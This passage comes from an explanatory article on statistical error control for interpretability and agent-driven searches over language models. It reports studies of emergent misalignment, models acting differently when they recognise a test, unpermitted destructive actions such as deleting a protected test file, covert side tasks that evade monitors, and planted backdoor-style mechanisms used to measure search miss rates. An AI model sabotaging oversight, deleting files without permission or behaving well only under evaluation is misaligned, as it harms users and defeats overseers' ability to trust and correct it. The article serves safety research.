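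The researcher has to specify in advance the one quantity each guarantee covers and the mix of interventions. The result can depend heavily on the mix. One simplified network agreed with the original on 99% of tests when each test swapped about a tenth of its hidden units between two images, but on only 69% when each test swapped half. To scan K components, the paper suggests dividing the 5% error rate by K. With a million components, the gambler would need $20 million instead of $20. Since the money grows roughly exponentially when m is wrong, reaching $20 million takes about 5.6 times as many tests per component.

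### E-values and the eBH rule

The gambler's money is an e-value. Under the null hypothesis, its expected value is at most 1, so its chance of reaching any amount c is at most 1/c. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) uses this bound to control the FWER. It rejects a null hypothesis only if the e-value for that hypothesis is at least K/δ, where K is the number of hypotheses and δ is the permitted error probability.

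A researcher who has a p-value can convert it into an e-value with

E = κ × p^(κ − 1)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1, fixed in advance. With κ = 0.5, p-values of 0.01, 0.25 and 0.04 become 5, 1 and 2.5. If they come from three fresh batches of prompts, the researcher can multiply them, which gives 12.5. P-values don't combine like this. Ten p-values of 0.5 are no evidence of anything, yet their product is about 0.001.

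The e-BH procedure controls the false discovery rate however the e-values are correlated. This suits model components because researchers usually measure them all on the same prompts. Reporting R of K hypotheses at a target rate of α requires each of the R to have an e-value of at least K / (αR).

With a million hypotheses and a target of 0.1, eBH requires the following e-values. The next two columns give the p-value that a single batch would need, and the last gives the Benjamini–Hochberg limit at the same rank.

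| Findings | E-value each | p-value, κ = 0.5 | p-value, κ = 0.1 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000,000 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁷ |
| 100 | 100,000 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ |

For a single finding, eBH needs about 2.2 times as many prompts as Benjamini–Hochberg with κ = 0.5, and about 1.3 times as many with κ = 0.1. The smaller κ isn't always better, because it shrinks the running e-value more after an unremarkable batch. A p-value of 0.5 multiplies the e-value by 0.71 with κ = 0.5, but by 0.19 with κ = 0.1.

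### Agents that invent hypotheses

AI agents can now look for patterns in another model's behaviour by repeatedly proposing a hypothesis and querying the model. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, measured how often the patterns that agents report are real. In one task, the agent looked for dishes whose recipes a model writes at greater length in French than in English. In others, it looked for prompts that make an image model favour right-handed people or cats of a certain colour. The researchers checked each reported pattern by trying to reproduce it with 100 new queries.

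Without correction, the false discovery rate ranged from about 40% to 95%, depending on the search strategy. Asking the model about itself produced the highest rate. In one case, this led the agent to report that an image model completes dense symmetrical patterns correctly less than 90% of the time. On fresh queries, the model got 99 out of 100 right.

The FDR also depended on the model running the agent. On the recipe task, a strategy of trying edge cases had an FDR of 83% with Gemini-3.5-Flash, 75% with GPT-4o and 8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The order reversed with a strategy of keeping a research log, which had an FDR of 19% with Gemini, 31% with GPT-4o and 45% with Claude.

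Madras and colleagues first tried eBH as an extra step. The agent used half of its queries to search and the other half to test its hypotheses on new data, and eBH then selected which hypotheses to report. In most cases, this brought the FDR close to or below the 10% target. On the image tasks, the FDR remained at 19% for the strategy of asking the model, perhaps because some hypotheses were too vague to test properly. For the same number of queries, the extra step reduced true discoveries by 36% on average.

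One reason for the loss is that eBH needs K in advance. If an agent might test 30 hypotheses but tests only 15, every e-value has to be twice as large as necessary. Using the actual number isn't safe either, because the agent could stop proposing hypotheses as soon as a lucky e-value was high enough for the number tested so far. Their method, DISCO, makes it possible to use the actual number by limiting what the agent sees:

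1. The agent proposes a new hypothesis or returns to an old one.
2. A separate process runs a batch of fresh queries, converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it into the hypothesis's running total.
3. The agent learns only which broad band the total falls in. It doesn't see the model's outputs.
4. Testing of a hypothesis ends when its total reaches a cap, 50 in these experiments, or after three batches.
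5. When the queries run out, eBH uses the actual number of hypotheses, at a slightly adjusted target.

In the simplest case, with just one band below the cap, the guarantee is

FDR ≤ α × A + K × H

K is the largest number of hypotheses the agent could test, H is the chance that a useless hypothesis reaches the cap, and A is the average final e-value of a useless one that doesn't. With κ = 0.5, a cap of 200 and at most 30 hypotheses, a target of 5% gives 0.05 × 1.00 + 30 × 0.00006, or about 5.2%. In the experiments, Madras and colleagues used a version that they calculate after the run, which had a failure probability of about 4% on text tasks and 2% on image tasks.

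The table shows the average number of true discoveries per run and the estimated FDR, with a target of 10%.

| Method | Text tasks | Image tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Research log, no correction | 4.0, 27% | 3.5, 53% |
| Research log with eBH | 3.0, 2% | 2.4, 10% |
| Batch-by-batch testing, eBH with K fixed | 4.4, 1% | 4.1, 0% |
| DISCO | 7.1, 0% | 6.9, 1% |
| Report any e-value above 10 | 7.9, 1% | 5.9, 1% |

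DISCO found 60% to 70% more true patterns than the version with K fixed in advance. On the symmetry task, however, both versions made about one true discovery per run, while the uncorrected research log contained more than two.

The rule in the last row makes no correction for the number of hypotheses, yet it had almost no false discoveries. This is probably because the agents proposed mostly good hypotheses, which left few useless ones to pass by luck. Madras and colleagues also simulated a search for rare patterns, which is much more like a search through model components. In that simulation, the same rule exceeded the target FDR, while DISCO stayed within it.

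A discovery counts as "true" here if the same agent could reproduce it by writing queries in the same way. Madras and colleagues leave open whether the patterns hold for prompts written differently.

### What a search over components would need

DISCO tests statements about behaviour, and it tested at most 8 to 30 of them per run. With a million hypotheses and the settings in the 5.2% example, the term K × H would be 60, so the procedure would guarantee nothing about the FDR. A higher cap solves this, because H can't exceed 1 divided by the cap. With a cap of 100 million, K × H would add at most one percentage point to the FDR. The cap of 50 would be useless with a million hypotheses, because at a target of 10% eBH would report components with an e-value of 50 only if there were at least 200,000 of them.

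But a search through a fixed list doesn't need DISCO's main advantage, because the researcher knows from the start that there are a million components and can run eBH with K set to a million. The guarantee still holds if the researcher tests every component on a few prompts, stops testing the weak ones and uses the remaining compute on the promising ones, because an e-value stays valid no matter when testing stops. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* names this combination of e-values and FDR control as its next step.

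The e-values would have to come from interventions to measure a component's effect rather than an association. Betting on patched effects would do this. It would also avoid the unreliable tail of the normal distribution, because the bets require only that the effects have known limits. For example, if the researcher clips all effects to between −1 and 1, and the null hypothesis is that a component's average effect is at most 0.1, each prompt pair multiplies the e-value by 1 + λ(effect − 0.1).

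For example, take a component with an effect of 0.8 on half the pairs and −0.2 on the other half, and a constant bet of λ = 0.5. Its e-value grows by about 7% per pair on average, so at a target FDR of 10% it typically needs this many:

| Components tested | Findings | E-value each | Prompt pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 10,000,000 | about 235 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 100,000 | about 170 |
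| 1,000 | 1 | 10,000 | about 135 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | about 70 |

The last two rows assume that attribution patching has chosen the 1,000 candidates on separate prompts. Screening reduces the number of pairs needed for a single finding by less than half, but only a thousandth as many components have to be patched. The FDR guarantee then covers only the candidates.

DISCO would be more useful for hypotheses that nobody can list in advance, such as groups of features that might replace one another. There are too many such groups to test them all, so an agent that tests a few hundred promising ones gains a lot if only those count towards K. The agent would have to choose them without seeing detailed results, but this restriction didn't reduce true discoveries on the text tasks. Agents that saw only broad bands made 8.9 true discoveries per run, compared with 5.3 for agents that saw the exact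 e-values and summaries of the outputs.

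## How far can existing searches for safety-relevant features be trusted?

AI companies have searched their own models for features behind misaligned behaviour. None of the three searches described here reports an error rate for its list of features, but each can be read as a mediation test in two stages. One stage looks for features that respond to the exposure. The other uses steering, which adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's activations, or subtracts it, to see whether the output changes. Steering makes several of the findings credible, but it is much harder to tell what the searches missed.

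### OpenAI's persona features

Fine-tuning a model (training it further) on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong advice about car repairs, may cause it to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for the features responsible in OpenAI's GPT-4o. The exposure is the fine-tuning, and the outcome is the share of malicious answers to 44 test questions.

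1. Train an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer. Compute each feature's average activation on the test questions before and after fine-tuning.
2. Rank the features by how much their activation rose, averaged over nine models fine-tuned on bad data, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer the original GPT-4o towards each of the 1,000 at one fixed strength, and keep the 40 that produce the most malicious answers.
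4. For each of the 40, find the highest of 15 strengths that leaves at most 10% of answers incoherent. Keep the ten features with the strongest effects.
5. Steer the misaligned models away from each of the ten, and check that their answers improve.

The feature with the strongest effect was tenth in the activation ranking. Wang and colleagues named it "toxic persona" because, in ordinary text, it is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Several of the other features relate to sarcasm.

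Step 2 estimates alpha, and steps 3 and 4 test beta. Step 5 comes closest to measuring the indirect effect, because it counteracts the feature in an exposed model.

These cutoffs keep a fixed number of components, so they don't control an error rate, but it would have been easy to state one for the steering stage. Suppose that steering towards a useless feature produces a malicious answer 1% of the time. The search ran 1,000 steering tests and then 600 more (40 features at 15 strengths), so a Bonferroni correction would put the threshold at about 0.00003. If the model answers each of the 44 questions once, a feature needs at least six malicious answers to pass. Under these assumptions, a strong steering effect is very unlikely to be luck. The 1% is a guess, but steering towards random features at the same strength would provide a measured rate.

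The ranking, selection and tuning all used the same 44 questions, which probably inflates the ten reported effects somewhat. Other results for the toxic persona feature came from new material. On a broader set of questions, steering towards the feature produced more recommendations of illegal acts, but not more factual errors. The feature was also more active in a version of GPT-4o that was trained to cheat on coding tasks and gave no malicious answers to the 44 questions. Steering the original model towards the feature made it more likely to sabotage oversight and invent facts, but not to be deceptive about tool use. Together, these results would be hard to explain as a chance finding.

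The steering experiments don't establish whether the misaligned models normally depend on the feature. The researchers chose steering strengths to get a large effect, not to match the change that fine-tuning causes, and steering that strongly could produce malicious answers through a mechanism that fine-tuning doesn't use. A more direct test would return the feature to its pre-fine-tuning level in a fine-tuned model and measure how much misalignment remains. Other features probably contribute too, because no single feature produced the same mix of bad behaviours as any fine-tuned model.

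A later study, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), starts from the same kind of ranking and takes the top 200 features for each subject of the training data. It then selects among them by hand, favouring features whose descriptions mention topics such as harmful content, deception or mockery. This saves work but could easily discard real mechanisms. OpenAI's final ten included features for conflict in fiction, miscellaneous narration and first-person narrative, which few people would have picked by name.

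### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would in real use. For Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, researchers studied this with 100 invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of them, but in over 80% it remarked that the situation looked like a test. The researchers then steered the model away from 14 directions that might represent this awareness, one at a time:

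- four SAE features, including one for "fake or suspicious content", that had become more active on such scenarios during post-training, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour as an assistant;
- six SAE features found by ad hoc methods, such as looking at what was active when the model mentioned a test;
- four directions computed from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real scenario.

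Only the first four came from a test of the response to post-training. The other ten went more or less straight to the test of their effect on output.

Steering away from any of the 14 made the model mention tests less often. For some, it also raised the rate of misaligned actions, to 8–9% at most. Ten random SAE features, subtracted at the same strength, reduced the mentions less and produced no misaligned actions. This control makes it unlikely that steering this strongly in just any direction would have had the same effect.

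However, even if none of ten random features has an effect, up to 26% of all such features could still have one, at 95% confidence. With a Bonferroni correction for 14 tests, a direction would have to beat at least 279 random features to show that it has a larger effect than they do. On 100 scenarios, that takes about 28,000 runs, which a large AI company can afford.

The effect also varied between tests. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, the rate of misaligned actions rose from zero to a few percent, which is only one or a few cases. In scenarios about financial crime, it stayed at zero. Longer conversations with an automated auditor provide better evidence. Steering away from the "fake or suspicious content" feature in these conversations increased several kinds of bad behaviour, and the strongest effects clearly exceeded those of random features.

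Anthropic also checked whether the features matter when nobody is steering. Researchers collected 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model, which misbehaved often enough for a comparison. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the four features' activations predicted misalignment only slightly better than chance. This suggests that the features play at most a small role in the differences between responses. They could still play a larger role overall, because a feature that is equally active in every scenario could matter a great deal without predicting which responses are misaligned.

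### Destructive actions in Claude Mythos Preview

For the April 2026 system card, Anthropic began by measuring how steering affected the model's output. The behaviour they studied was destructive action without permission, such as deleting files the user hadn't asked the model to delete. Researchers cut off real coding sessions just before such an action, then steered the model as it continued. They tried a large panel of directions they expected to matter, including emotions, personality traits and SAE features.

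Steering towards calm, positive emotions made destructive actions more common. Steering towards frustration or paranoia, or towards traits such as caution, made them rarer, apparently because the model deliberated more before acting. In sessions without steering, the positive emotions were more active before destructive actions than in similar harmless sessions, and the other emotions and the traits were less active. This agreement is better evidence than steering alone that these emotions and traits affect destructive actions in normal use. But the comparison is observational, so something else, such as a task that looked easy, could have affected both the emotions and the action.

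In the same investigation, Anthropic found no clear relationship between an SAE feature's steering effect and how much its activation changed over post-training. If that is generally true, OpenAI's method of ranking features by how much their activation rose is a poor way to choose candidates. The method probably works better after a short fine-tuning on narrow data, where the relevant change stands out, and Wang and colleagues describe their own case as relatively easy.

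Second, a feature's effect can reverse with steering strength. In some settings, steering moderately towards a feature for a forbidden action made the model more likely to take that action, while steering more strongly made it refuse. A search that steers every candidate at only one strength could miss such a feature or get the direction of its effect wrong.

### Do activation scores predict effects?

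Guo and colleagues tested this in four models, on tasks such as recalling capitals and adding numbers. For each of 28 combinations of model and task, they looked for the feature with the largest effect per unit of steering among those selected by their importance test. The test's own score ranked that feature first in 4 of the 28, compared with about 3.3 expected from random choice. The gradient identified it in all 28 when the steering was small, in 16 when the steering equalled the feature's highest activation, and in only 5 when it was five times that size.

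They also used six rules to choose sets of up to ten features, then switched off each set on prompts that had not been used for the gradient-based choice. The effects here are averaged over the 28 combinations and measured in standard deviations of the log probability of the right answer.

| Rule for choosing features | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.07 |
| Importance test | 0.58 |
| Difference in average activation | 0.35 |
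| Rank test | 0.14 |
| Correlation | 0.12 |
| Regression coefficient | 0.01 |

The rule most like OpenAI's ranking is the difference in average activation, and the features it chose had about a third of the effect of those chosen by gradient. Much of that gap comes from Gemma-2-9B, since the two rules did equally well in Gemma-2-2B. The difference between the gradient rule and the importance test could be due to chance. None of the tasks concerned safety, and the gradient rule had an advantage because it selects features for exactly the effect that the experiment measured.

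If a search goes on to steer every candidate, a poor ranking does harm mainly by keeping real mechanisms out of the steering stage.

### What an empty list means

A search that always returns an empty list has a false discovery rate of zero, however many real mechanisms it misses. A search can miss a real mechanism at several stages.

An SAE may have no feature for the mechanism that researchers are looking for. In one training session, Claude Mythos Preview deleted a test file after being told not to modify test files. A tool that turns activations into written descriptions produced phrases about grading on roughly 10% of the tokens, yet Anthropic found no SAE feature for awareness of a grader. The researchers suspect the SAE was too small to have learned one.

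The ranking may leave out a relevant feature. Wang and colleagues repeated their ranking with examples from the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 questions, as an auditor would have to do before anyone knew what the misbehaviour was. Of the ten features already known, the four strongest stayed in the top 100, but two fell outside the top 1,000, a miss rate of 20%. The true rate could be higher, because this figure doesn't count features that both rankings missed.

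Finally, steering may fail to reveal it, because the strength is wrong or because another component takes over.

An empty list is more reassuring if the search was likely to find a mechanism that existed. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model contains a mechanism for deception, and the search never raises a false alarm. If the search finds such mechanisms half the time, an empty list lowers the probability from 10% to 5.3%. If it finds 90% of them, the probability falls to 1.1%. This calculation requires an estimate of the search's miss rate.

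The same problem affects monitoring of behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of internal use found no overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception. It also describes Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models tested at completing covert tasks without detection, which makes the monitoring result less reassuring.

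### Planting a mechanism

One way to measure the miss rate is to hide something on purpose and see whether the search finds it:

1. Make 40 copies of a model. Train 20 of them to do something harmful in rare circumstances, such as writing insecure code for one particular company. Give the other 20 similar but harmless training.
2. Check that the first 20 have learned the behaviour.
3. Give all 40, in random order, to a team that doesn't know which are which, and have it run its usual search.
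4. Count the planted behaviours that the team finds, and the false alarms among the harmless copies.

This shows whether the search detects that something is wrong. To check whether it finds the right components, researchers also have to control where they plant the mechanism, for example by training only one layer.

Twenty copies give a rough estimate of the miss rate. If the team finds 14 of the 20, the estimated miss rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12% to 54%. Even if it finds all 20, the true miss rate could be as high as 14%. To show that the rate is below 5%, the team would have to test 59 copies and find them all.

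Planted mechanisms are probably easier to find than natural ones, since they come from a short burst of training on one thing. Varying the difficulty of the test can help with this. Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples into good training data, and the toxic persona feature rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad. The model gave no malicious answers at that point, and misalignment appeared only when somewhere between 25% and 75% were bad. A planted test could vary the share of bad examples in the same way to find the weakest mechanism that a search still detects. It should also include mechanisms with backups, and ones planted early and followed by a lot of unrelated training.

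Anthropic already tests transcript monitors in a similar way. Researchers instruct a model to carry out a secret side task and count how often the monitor detects it. In one such test, the monitor also flagged about 2% of transcripts that had no side task. A search for features also needs both a measured detection rate and a measured false-positive rate.

### Choosing a threshold by the cost of errors

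With an estimate of the miss rate, a researcher can weigh the two kinds of error against each other. Let P be the probability that a component with a given score is real. Following it up is worthwhile if

P × cost of a miss > (1 − P) × cost of a false lead

If missing a safety-relevant component is 99 times as bad as following a false lead, any component with more than a 1% chance of being safety-relevant is worth examining further.

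Suppose a search covers 10,000 components, ten of which are real. Scores have a standard deviation of 1, with a mean of 0 for useless components and 3.5 for real ones. Checking a false lead takes one hour. The last two columns give the total expected loss in hours if each missed mechanism counts as 10 hours or as 1,000.

| p-value threshold | False leads | Real ones missed | Share of list false | Total, miss = 10 | Total, miss = 1,000 |
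|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 500 | 0.3 | 98% | 503 | 820 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.2 | 92% | 112 | 1,300 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 3.4 | 60% | 44 | 3,400 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 5.9 | 20% | 60 | 5,900 |
| 0.000005 (Bonferroni) | 0.05 | 8.2 | 3% | 82 | 8,200 |

The best of these thresholds is 0.001 if missing a mechanism is as bad as losing 10 hours of work, and 0.05 if it is as bad as losing 1,000 hours. In the second case, 0.05 is still best even though 98% of the resulting list is false discoveries. The Bonferroni threshold gives the fewest false discoveries but misses eight of the ten mechanisms.

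A list that is 98% false is acceptable only as a list of things to check. If a company plans to announce that it has found the mechanism for deception, or to suppress a feature in a model that millions of people use, a false finding does far more harm than wasting an hour. The researcher then needs to test the remaining components with interventions on new prompts and apply a second, strict threshold to the results. With about 510 components left, a Bonferroni correction at that stage requires a p-value of only about 0.0001. Neither threshold can help find a mechanism that the SAE has no feature for.

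When monitoring training transcripts, Anthropic used a lenient first cutoff of this kind, the top 1% on a calibration set, and relied on later filtering and human review to remove false alarms. If 50 features each had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, at least one would flag about 40% of harmless transcripts. How lenient the cutoff can be therefore depends on how many false alarms the later steps can handle.
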